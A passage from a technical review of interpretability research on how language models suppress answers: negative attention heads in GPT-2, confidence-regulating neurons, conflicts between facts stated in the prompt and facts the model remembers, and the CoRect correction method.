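where $\pi$ is the capital's logit minus the vocabulary average in the original run, and $\hat\pi$ is the same quantity after the replacement. A positive value means that the head normally lowers the capital. In the last layers, only L10H7 and L11H10 stood out as harmful. They did so with and without solved examples, and also when the prompt put the country first ("France's capital is").

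Lv and colleagues then blocked the country information in both heads' outputs and applied the logit lens at every layer. The country's name fell less in layer 10 but still fell steeply in layer 11. The capital's final probability rose slightly but stayed low.

The two results are compatible because the first concerns a logit and the second a probability. "France" and "Paris" occur in similar contexts, so their unembedding rows probably overlap. A head that lowers the logit for "France" would then also lower the one for "Paris" a little, and blocking the head would raise both. In the unmodified model, the average final probability is 5.5% for the capital, 2.0% for the country, and 92.5% for all other tokens combined. If blocking the heads raised the capital's logit by 0.3 and the country's by 1.0, the capital's probability would rise to only about 7%. Path patching would correctly identify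 both heads as negative, but the other tokens would still have 88% of the probability.

### Heads that attend to the first token

In layer 11, the capital's probability falls from 32.9% to 13.4% after the attention heads, then to 5.5% after the MLP. Blocking the heads one at a time did not stop the fall, so Lv and colleagues suspected that many heads contribute to it.

Most heads in that layer put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt. Researchers often treat such heads as inactive, but they still produce output. In some heads, the OV circuit turned the first token's vector into support for "the", "a", "and" and punctuation, and in others into support for letters and word fragments unrelated to the question. Lv and colleagues propose that these outputs together dilute the support for the capital.

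The search for harmful heads was poorly suited to finding this because it used mean ablation, which leaves constant effects in place. A head that attends to the first token probably writes much the same vector on every prompt, so mean ablation would largely preserve its effect. Zero ablation has other problems, but it would be more likely to reveal that effect. The finding that only two late heads are harmful may therefore partly reflect the choice of mean ablation.

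To test their proposal, Lv and colleagues masked the attention in layer 11 so that each head could attend only to the last position, where the model makes its prediction. Measured after the heads, the capital's probability rose from 13.41% to 31.68%, almost its level before the layer.

This is good evidence that the heads' attention to earlier positions causes that part of the fall. It is weaker evidence about the first token in particular, because the mask also hides the country's name. L11H10 can no longer attend to "France" and suppress it, which may be why the country's probability at the same point rises from 8.5% to 20.2%. The mask also forces every head to put all its attention on the last position. The capital is already a leading prediction there, so a head that copies what it attends to could strengthen that prediction. A better test would keep the attention weights unchanged and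 remove only what each head copies from the first token.

### The last MLP and the average word

For the MLP's part, Lv and colleagues used the same kind of regression as for MLP10. They approximated the output of MLP11 as

$$m_{11} \approx b + \sum_h w_h\, a_{11,h} + w_r\, r_{10}$$

where $a_{11,h}$ is the output of head $h$, $r_{10}$ is the residual stream entering the layer, and $b$ is a vector that stays the same for all prompts. A positive weight $w_h$ means that the MLP amplifies that head's output. Eight of the twelve weights were positive, with the largest (1.55) for L11H5. The weight on the incoming stream, which contains most of the support for the capital, was only 0.01. On this account, the MLP reinforces much of what the heads have just written, including their support for common words.

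The constant vector $b$ seems to favour common words too. Lv and colleagues compared it with the average unembedding row, weighted by how often each token occurs in OpenWebText:

$$\bar w = \sum_v f_v\, W_U[v]$$

Here $f_v$ is the relative frequency of token $v$. In GPT-2 small, the cosine similarity between $b$ and $\bar w$ was 0.933. Some of that similarity may not affect the output probabilities. If all the unembedding rows share a common component, writing along it raises every logit equally, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. Subtracting the unweighted average row before the comparison would show how much of the similarity comes from token frequency.

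They also tested whether $b$ points away from the capital and towards the average word within the plane those two directions define. The cosine similarity was 0.976 in GPT-2 medium and 0.661 in GPT-2 large, but relatively small in GPT-2 small. The constant part of the MLP's output in GPT-2 small therefore seems to promote common words without specifically suppressing "Paris".

Subtracting $b$ from the residual stream, in addition to masking the attention, restored much of the lost probability:

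| Solved examples in the prompt | Capital before layer 11 | Final output | Output with mask | Output with mask and without $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 5.5% | 15.5% | 25.9% |
| One | 74.8% | 31.4% | 52.1% | 63.5% |
| Two | 77.6% | 44.3% | 63.1% | 70.8% |

For prompts without solved examples, the paper's main text gives an improvement from 5.53% to 25.93%, while its appendix gives one from 15.51% to 25.93%. The plotted values show that both are correct, because 5.53% is for the unmodified output and 15.51% is for the output with only the mask. The mask therefore adds about 10 percentage points, and subtracting $b$ adds about 10 more.

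In the unmodified model, the heads and the MLP lower the answer by fairly similar amounts. Going by the average probabilities, the heads divide the capital's odds by about 3.2 and the MLP divides them by 2.6. The heads remove more percentage points (19.5, compared with 7.9 for the MLP) partly because they act on a probability of 33%, while the MLP acts on one of 13%, and the same change in logits moves the higher probability by more points.

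### Other questions and larger models

The pattern also appears when GPT-2 small completes prompts about a product's developer, such as "Firefox is developed by". The correct company had a probability of 19.0% at the output, 30.0% with the mask and 41.3% with both corrections.

The corrections help much less on prompts like "France's capital is". The capital's probability was only 8.6% before layer 11 and 1.7% at the output, and both corrections together raised it to only 5.3%. Most of the difficulty arises in earlier layers. The real L11H2 also has more influence on these prompts, and Lv and colleagues identify it as a head that moves information to the last position. It is unrelated to the suppressor called L11H2 in the invented Australia example.

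In OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta, the last layer also lowered the right answer's probability, and the corrections reduced the effect. Llama-2-7B and its chat version only partly fit the account. Their last-layer heads raised the capital's probability on average, and only one of them, L31H8, attended mainly to the first token. The last MLP still lowered the capital's probability. Subtracting the MLP's constant vector raised the capital's final probability from 29.1% to 61.1% in the base model, and from 76.6% to 87.2% in the chat model.

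Lv and colleagues call their explanation of the last MLP anecdotal because they tested it only in the GPT-2 family. They lacked the training data to calculate $\bar w$ for the other models. The Llama results show that a constant part of the MLP's output lowers the capital's score, but they don't show that this part points towards common words.

### Neurons that adjust confidence

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes two groups of neurons in the last MLP that change how confident a model is. Neurons are the units whose activations determine what the MLP writes.

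Entropy neurons have large output weights but write almost entirely in directions that barely affect any logit. GPT-2 small has about a dozen such directions among its 768. Writing there increases the final normalisation scale, which shrinks all the logits together. To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced neurons' activations with their averages, first letting the normalisation scale change and then holding it fixed. Holding it fixed removed much of the effect on the loss for six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They also found entropy neurons in GPT-2 medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama-2 7B.

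The clearest example is neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 small. When a text repeats itself, the model becomes very sure of the next token, and this neuron counteracts that confidence. Stolfo and colleagues repeated passages of 100 tokens and prevented the neuron's activation from rising above its first-pass average. The entropy of the model's predictions on the second pass fell by up to 70%.

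The neuron responds to induction heads. Stolfo and colleagues switched off three of these heads by forcing them to attend only to the first token, and the neuron's activation dropped to near its level on text without repetition. This method assumes that a head does little when it attends to the first token, which is doubtful for the last layer if Lv and colleagues are right. But the assumption may hold for these three heads, which are in layers 5 and 6.

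Token frequency neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency $f_t$. If such a neuron contributes with strength $\alpha$, the new probabilities are

$$p'(t) \propto p(t)\, f_t^{\,\alpha}$$

so a positive $\alpha$ favours common words. Stolfo and colleagues found these neurons in Pythia 410M, Pythia 1B and GPT-2 small. Their effect resembles the push towards an average word that Lv and colleagues describe, but it does not always favour common words. One neuron in Pythia 410M lowers the model's confidence by suppressing common words and promoting rare ones. On average, that model predicts common words even more often than their frequency justifies, so lowering them brings its predictions closer to the true word frequencies.

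### Why lowering a right answer can reduce the loss

Both research groups explain these effects as hedging. As with L10H7, making some right answers less likely can still reduce the average loss, because confident mistakes add so much to it. Stolfo and colleagues tested this directly on neuron 2378 and found that it slightly increased the loss when the model's prediction was correct and prevented very large losses when the model was confidently wrong. In one web text, the model gave "otherapy" a high probability after "Mes", but the writer had misspelled the word as "Mesotheraphy". The neuron activated there and reduced the loss.

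The average probabilities that Lv and colleagues report give a rough estimate of when layer 11 as a whole reduces the average loss. The layer lowers the capital's probability from 32.9% to 5.5%, which adds about 1.8 to the loss whenever the capital is the next word. It also raises the total probability of all words other than the capital and the country from 38.5% to 92.5%. If each of those words becomes 2.4 times as likely, the loss falls by about 0.9 whenever one of them comes next. The layer therefore reduces the average loss if the capital comes next less than about a third of the time.

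That seems plausible for web text, where "the capital of France is" may well be followed by "a city" or "not". In that case, the model's uncertainty is about which word comes next, and not necessarily about which city is the capital.

### More confidence or more correct answers?

Undoing a hedge corrects a factual error only if it changes the top answer. Entropy neurons can hardly do that, because they rescale all the logits, which leaves their order unchanged. If "Sydney" already leads "Canberra", removing a neuron that lowers confidence only raises the model's confidence in the wrong city. When Stolfo and colleagues ablated last-layer neurons in Llama-2 7B, removing entropy neurons changed the model's confidence but rarely its top prediction.

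A shift towards common words can change how the candidate tokens rank. If "the" is 1,000 times as frequent as "Canberra", a shift with $\alpha = 0.1$ moves the logit difference by 0.7 in favour of "the". Undoing the shift could therefore be enough to make the model name the city immediately instead of starting with "the". If "Sydney" is ten times as frequent as "Canberra", the same shift favours "Sydney" by only 0.2, so undoing it would change the answer from "Sydney" to "Canberra" only if the two were nearly tied.

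The corrections in GPT-2 small seem to work mainly against common words. They raise the capital's probability from 5.5% to 25.9%, but they raise the country's by a larger factor, from 2.0% to 14.6%. The capital is 2.8 times as likely as the country in the unmodified output and only 1.8 times as likely after both corrections. So the last layer lowers "Paris" but also raises it relative to "France", and the corrections partly reverse that second effect.

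Lv and colleagues base their claim of better factual recall on the average probability of the right capital, not on the number of prompts the model answered correctly. Without solved examples, the capital probably becomes the top token on more prompts, because its probability rises so much relative to words such as "not". With two solved examples, its probability already averages 44% before any correction, so much of the rise to 71% could come from prompts the model was already answering correctly.

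To test whether the corrections fix factual errors, an experimenter could apply them only to prompts where the model ranks a wrong city above the correct one, and measure the logit of "Canberra" minus that of "Sydney" before and after. If the last layer only hedges, both cities' logits will rise relative to that of "the", and the difference between them will hardly change.

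## When the prompt contains a rival answer or forbids the right one

Many real prompts contain an answer that conflicts with the one the model learned in training, or forbid the learned answer. For example, a user may state something false, a search system may supply a conflicting document, or an instruction may rule out a word. These conflicts are easier to study than ordinary errors because the experimenter knows both candidate answers in advance. They also provide some of the clearest examples of suppression, although the suppressed answer is often one the model should not give.

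### A false capital in the prompt

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) used prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The model can repeat "London" or recall "Warsaw". They built 62,992 of these prompts from 248 countries and ran them through GPT-2 and Pythia models. Larger models recalled the true capital more often, especially for countries that are common in the training text. Models also repeated an obscure false city like Palikir more readily than Beijing.

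To find the heads involved in Pythia-1.4B, they used direct logit attribution on 200 prompts, then tested the strongest candidates by multiplying what each head copies by a factor $\alpha$. A factor of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the head's contribution, and a negative factor reverses it. They settled on a "memory head", L15H7, which favours the remembered capital, and an "in-context head" in layer 19, which favours the stated one. (The paper gives the second head's number as 4, 12 and 14 in different places.)

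Without any intervention, the model gave the false capital on 26% of prompts and the true one on 43%. With L15H7 multiplied by −0.7, it gave the false capital on 86.2% and the true one on only 4%. This is a large effect for one head, but the negative factor reversed the head's output instead of just removing it. If L15H7 normally adds 2 logits to "Warsaw" relative to "London", removing it would lower "Warsaw" by 2 logits relative to "London", and multiplying it by −0.7 would lower it by 3.4. The researchers had in effect turned a helpful head into a suppressor. The result shows how much damage one suppressor could do, but it doesn't show that the unmodified model has one.

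Getting the model to give the true capital was harder. Strengthening L15H7 raised the share of true capitals only from 43% to 50%, and weakening the in-context head also helped little. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick suggest that changing attention alone may not be enough if the MLP layers store the facts.

L15H7 also turned out to be specialised, and seems to handle places rather than truth in general. Its OV circuit mostly writes geographical words. Applying the same factor to prompts from CounterFact, a dataset that covers many kinds of facts, made the model give fewer true answers, fewer stated answers, and more that were neither.

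### "iPhone was developed by Google"

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) took facts from CounterFact and put a false version of each fact before the sentence to be completed, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They ran 10,000 such prompts through GPT-2 small and another 10,000 through Pythia-6.9B. GPT-2 small assigned the false answer a higher probability than the true one 96% of the time.

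In GPT-2 small, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 copy the right name in the task with Mary and John. Here they copy the false company, "Google", as does L10H10. The two negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, supply about 70% of all the head contributions that favour the true answer, "Apple", over "Google". They attend to "Google" and lower its logit, by 1.13 and 1.05 on average, and give no special support to "Apple". This copy suppression helps the true answer because the copied word is false.

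When Ortu and colleagues ablated both heads, L10H7 and L11H10, the share of true answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. On these prompts, unlike in the name task, the two heads therefore support the right answer instead of suppressing it, if the right answer is the true one. But a prompt that begins with "Redefine:" could be a request to answer "Google", in which case the heads work against the instruction.

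They then strengthened the heads by multiplying each one's attention weight from the last position to "Google" by 5, leaving all other weights unchanged. This raised the share of true answers from 4% to about 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, doing the same to three heads raised it from 30% to about 50%.

In GPT-2 small this changes only two of 33,264 attention weights, but by a large amount. A head's weights normally add up to one, and here a weight of 0.5 becomes 2.5. If nearly all of each head's effect comes from reading "Google", the change makes each head lower that word's logit by roughly another 4, far more than either head does in a normal run. The ablation gives a better idea of what the heads normally do, which is to rescue the true answer on about 3.5% of the prompts.

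### How much depends on the prompts

Two groups at the University of Amsterdam, with one author in common, repeated this work. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, first found a fault in the data. Every prompt should have used a fact that the model completes correctly when nothing false precedes it, because otherwise there is no evidence that the model can recall it. This was true of 9,137 of 10,000 prompts for Pythia-6.9B but only 5,179 for GPT-2 small.

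They rebuilt the sets, and the main GPT-2 result survived. They then changed the opening word, and in a separate test replaced the repeated sentence with a question: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:". The table counts only prompts on which GPT-2 small gave either the true or the stated answer. (The paper calls the intervention "ablation", but it multiplies the two attention weights by 5 and so strengthens the heads.)

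| Prompt | True answers, unmodified | True answers, heads strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| "Review:" | 1.9% | 30.8% |
| "Fact Check:" | 3.4% | 32.1% |
| "Redefine:" | 5.0% | 46.1% |
| "Validate:" | 6.3% | 50.2% |
| "Redefine:" followed by a question | 49.8% | 94.0% |

Asking a question helped the true answer about as much as strengthening the heads did, though the comparison is not exact because the sets of prompts differ somewhat. The likely reason is that a repeated sentence makes the model more likely to copy its ending, and a question does so much less. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect from varying the sentences. With the usual repeated wording, GPT-2 small gave 412 true answers in 10,000. When the first sentence became "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google." and the second kept its old form, it gave 2,186.

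The 94.0% in the last row overstates the benefit of strengthening the two heads because it leaves out prompts where the model gave neither the true nor the stated answer. Strengthening the heads cut the stated answers from 2,171 to 175, but the true answers rose only from 2,158 to 2,751, or from 50% to 64% of all 4,329 prompts. On about 1,400 prompts, the model gave neither. Lowering the logit for "Google" does not retrieve "Apple", so the model outputs some third word unless "Apple" was already close behind.

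In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject also contains the true answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007 was developed by". When Campregher and colleagues multiplied the attention weights by 10, the best setting they found, GPT-2 small gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts and on 23% of the rest. More than 80% of its true answers therefore came from prompts in which it could have copied them. In Pythia-6.9B, strengthening the heads raised true answers from about 30% to 40% on prompts whose subject didn't contain the answer, so that model shows more signs of real recall.

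Dotsinski and colleagues found the same weakness when they sorted the prompts by subject. More than half concerned cars or computers, where product names often begin with the maker's name. Strengthening L10H7 and L11H10 put the true answer ahead in those two categories and in telecommunications. In every other category, the model still mostly repeated the false statement.

### The same heads suppress true statements

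Ortu and colleagues described L10H7 and L11H10 as supporting factual recall. Campregher and colleagues tested whether these heads instead suppress any copied word, true or false. They replaced each false statement in the prompts with the true one, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". If the heads suppressed only false answers, strengthening them should not hurt recall on these prompts.

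When the prompt contained a true statement, GPT-2 small gave the true answer less often the more the researchers strengthened the heads. The share of true answers fell below 90% when they multiplied the attention weights by 5 and below 70% when they multiplied them by 10. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at a factor of 10, mostly because it wrote "the" or "also" instead. The effect is smaller than with false statements because both memory and copying now support "Apple", which makes it harder to displace. Since the experiment relies on exaggerated attention weights, it doesn't show how often these heads prevent a true answer in an unmodified model, but it does show that their output doesn't depend on whether the word is true.

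Which answer a head favours can also depend on the kind of answer. In Pythia-6.9B, head L24H5 favours the stated answer when the answer is a place and the remembered one when it is a language. Its average effect over the whole dataset is close to zero (0.03 logits, standard deviation 0.78), so a search that ranks heads by their average effect would miss it. In GPT-2 small, the important heads vary in strength between categories, but each consistently favours either the stated answer or the remembered one.

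### A weaker division of labour in Llama

In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found one head, L27H20, that clearly favoured the false statement, while support for the true answer was spread over many heads. Switching off L27H20 had only a mild effect, and so did multiplying the relevant attention weights by 5 in the two heads that most favoured the truth. The share of true answers rose from 15% to 22%.

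They suggest that Llama may divide the work among more heads, or that the logit lens may have missed the important ones. The second explanation is plausible because they chose the heads by their direct effects alone. About half of the final logits for both answers also appeared only in the last layer, which they could not explain. McDougall and colleagues had already found weaker copy-suppressing heads in Llama 2, which fits the first explanation.

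### When memory overrides a correct document

Systems that retrieve a document before answering can fail in the opposite way, when the document is right but the model answers from memory. *CoRect* (Ma, Zhang and Nie, 2026) gives the example of a question about when Britain's right-to-buy housing scheme started. The document gives the year as 1980, but the model answers 1979.

They applied the logit lens to 500 conflict cases from Natural Questions, a collection of questions people typed into a search engine. In 282 of them (56%), the right answer ranked first in the vocabulary at some layer but was not the final output. It dropped from first place in the middle layers or soon after in 154 cases, and only at the last layer in 128.

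Ranking first in the whole vocabulary is a stricter test than beating a few decoys, but the count still lacks a base rate for how often wrong candidates rank first. The fairest candidates would be other names and dates from the same document, since copying heads might push any of them to the top for a layer or two. The 128 late cases also need a check that the model did not just put a word like "the" before its answer.

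One of their examples is doubtful. When asked how many episodes are in season 5 of a television series, the model favours "111" in its middle layers and then outputs "5". They score 111 as correct, but it looks more like a total for the whole series. The "5" could also come from the words "season 5" in the question rather than from memory.

Ma and colleagues blame the MLP layers, which they say overwrite the document's answer with a memorised one. Their main reason is earlier work that describes MLP layers as stores of facts. They also report that their method finds over 70% of the layers that causal tracing marks as harmful. But they did not compare the MLP layers with attention heads. Because the document contains the right answer, heads that make repeated words less likely are an obvious possible cause too.

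### The CoRect correction

An experimenter who knows the right answer can simply push the model towards it. Ma and colleagues wanted a method that works without that knowledge, so theirs first has to guess which token the document supports:

1. Run the model once on the full prompt and once on the instruction alone.
2. Score each token by how much the full prompt raises its log-probability, averaged over the logit lens readings of the last several layers.
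3. Among the highest-scoring tokens, give extra credit to those in the prompt that receive the most attention in the last layer. The winner is the target $t$.
4. Find every layer whose MLP output $m_l$ has a negative dot product with the target's unembedding row $w_t$, and replace that output with

$$m_l' = m_l - \alpha\,\frac{w_t\cdot m_l}{\lVert w_t\rVert^2}\,w_t$$

The new dot product is $(1-\alpha)\,(w_t\cdot m_l)$. If an MLP layer's original dot product was −0.8, setting $\alpha=1$ makes it zero and $\alpha=2$ makes it +0.8. With $\alpha$ above 1, the method therefore makes the layer promote the target instead of suppressing it.

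The table gives the percentage of answers that match exactly, averaged over six question-answering tests and separately for NQ-Swap. NQ-Swap replaces the answer in each document with another name, so that the document contradicts the answer the model learned in training. CAD is an older method that also compares runs with and without the document, but adjusts only the final output.

| Model | Six tests: unmodified | CAD | CoRect | NQ-Swap: unmodified | CAD | CoRect |
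|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9 | 67.8 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 79.4 | 80.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.1 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 60.7 | 80.1 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.3 | 51.5 | 59.0 | 44.5 | 65.7 | 70.4 |
| Llama-2-13B chat | 40.1 | 50.8 | 53.5 | 49.3 | 74.6 | 76.5 |

CoRect works well in practice but requires extra computation. In all four models, its average score is higher than CAD's and 5 to 13 points above the unmodified model's. It also worked better than forcing the model to output the target token, which in one case produced "Ciff Richard" instead of "Cliff Richard".

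The gains are weaker evidence about what causes the errors. On NQ-Swap, the most direct test of a conflict, CAD achieves most of the same improvement without changing any MLP layer, and it does slightly better than CoRect on Llama 3. CoRect also always pushes toward the target, so it would raise the target's logit even if the MLP layers had nothing to do with the error. Its test for harmful layers would also flag an MLP that lowers every logit equally, even though this doesn't change any probability. A useful control would add the same total push at layers that CoRect did not select.

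NQ-Swap also counts a model as correct when it follows a document that is factually wrong. A component that favors the remembered answer over the document's causes an error on that test, but in real use it would protect a user from a misleading document.

### Withholding a forbidden answer

In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) told Llama-2-7B-chat to answer truthfully in one word but never to say a forbidden word. For "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", they forbade "California" in one prompt and an irrelevant word, such as "Florida", in the paired prompt. Forbidding the right answer reduced its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 on average (about 7 in natural log-odds), and the model often gave a false answer instead.

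They split the final residual stream vector into 1,057 parts: the embedding, the outputs of 1,024 heads and the outputs of 32 MLP layers. For each part $i$, they took its output $r_i$ from the run that forbids the right answer and inserted it into the run that allows it:

$$\text{effect}_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{LO}\Big(r_i^{\text{forbid}} + \sum_{j\neq i} r_j^{\text{allow}}\Big) - \mathrm{LO}\Big(\sum_j r_j^{\text{allow}}\Big)\Big]$$

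LO is the log-odds of the right answer. Like direct logit attribution, this ignores any response from later layers.

Inserting the 35 parts of the 7B model with the strongest effects (28 heads and 7 MLP layers) lowered the right answer as much as inserting all 1,057. The 13B and 70B versions needed 36 and 34, although they have many more parts. The other 1,022 parts of the 7B model also have effects, but these roughly cancel, and some of the parts are heads that raise the forbidden word. The result doesn't point to a few decisive suppressors, because if the effects add up, the 35 parts lower the log-odds by an average of only about 0.2 each.

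The ten most important heads look like suppressors in the plain sense. On average they put 19.6% of their attention on the forbidden word, compared with 0.9% for the remaining heads, and their OV circuits tend to lower the word they read. The strongest, L18H9, puts 57.1% of its attention there. But L31H27, which ranks close behind the top ten, puts only 0.04% there. L19H13 is not among the 35, yet it attends to the forbidden word and writes against it more than L31H27 does. An experimenter who selected heads by attention pattern would find some of the important ones, miss others and include at least one that matters little.

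The suppressing heads attend more to the forbidden word when it is also the answer the model expects. This resembles L10H7, except that in L10H7 a predicted word draws attention mainly to its own earlier copy. Wang, Wang and colleagues combined the query from a run that forbade the right answer with the forbidden word from the partner run, and L18H9 attended to that word in much the same pattern. L18H9's attention therefore seems to depend at least partly on a word being marked as forbidden, whichever word it is. The researchers could not fully explain the attention of any suppressing head.

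### Leaving out answers already given

A model asked to list three cities in China must not repeat "Beijing" once it has written it. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They kept only the lists with three correct answers, leaving at least 100 for each model and topic.

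The MLP layers promoted all three answers at every step, including those already on the list. From about layer 28 of 32, both the attention and MLP layers then lowered the answers already given. On a logit lens plot for the second item, "Beijing" could therefore rise and fall much like a lost fact, although it is a correct answer that the model is right to drop because it is already on the list.

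To find the source of the suppression, Yan and Jia added up what each attention layer copied from the earlier answers and projected the sum onto the unembedding matrix. In the late layers, that sum lowered the logits of those answers. They then stopped the last position from attending to the earlier answers and compared the MLP outputs with those of the normal run. The late MLP layers lowered the earlier answers' logits more when the attention was intact, so part of their output is a response to the attention heads. The same kind of experiment could show whether MLP11 responds to L11H2 in the invented Australia example.

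Blocking access to the earlier answers disturbs recall as well as suppression, because the MLP layers use those answers to promote new ones. The study treats each attention layer as a whole and does not identify individual heads.

It also tracks only the first token of each answer, which can be ambiguous. Llama's list of Meryl Streep films begins with *The Devil Wears Prada* and *The Iron Lady*. At the second step, "The" begins both the previous answer and the next correct one. The model still wrote "The", so any suppression did not stop it from repeating a token the next answer required.

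### What falls, and whether it should

| Situation | Answer that falls | Parts involved | Is it an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement, GPT-2 small | The false answer | L10H7 and L11H10 | No, unless the prompt really asks for a new definition |
| True statement, with the heads strengthened | The true answer | The same two heads; three others in Pythia-6.9B | Yes |
| Document against memory | The document's answer | MLP layers, according to Ma and colleagues; heads not compared | Yes, if the document is right |
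| Forbidden word, Llama-2-7B-chat | The true answer | 28 heads and 7 MLP layers | It obeys the ban, but the reply is often false |
| List of answers | Answers already given | Late attention and MLP layers | No |

In every row, the answer whose score falls is already in the prompt, whereas "Canberra" does not appear in "The capital of Australia is". These cases are good evidence that models can lower the score of a word they have read, and that attention heads often contribute, but much weaker evidence that a head suppresses a fact the model has only recalled.

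Removing this kind of suppression could also fix one error and cause another. If the late layers of Llama 3 stopped lowering the scores of words from the prompt, the model might use the answer in a correct document more often, but it might also list Beijing twice. Anyone who finds a suppressor using prompts that contain the answer should test it again on the question alone before attributing an ordinary factual error to it.
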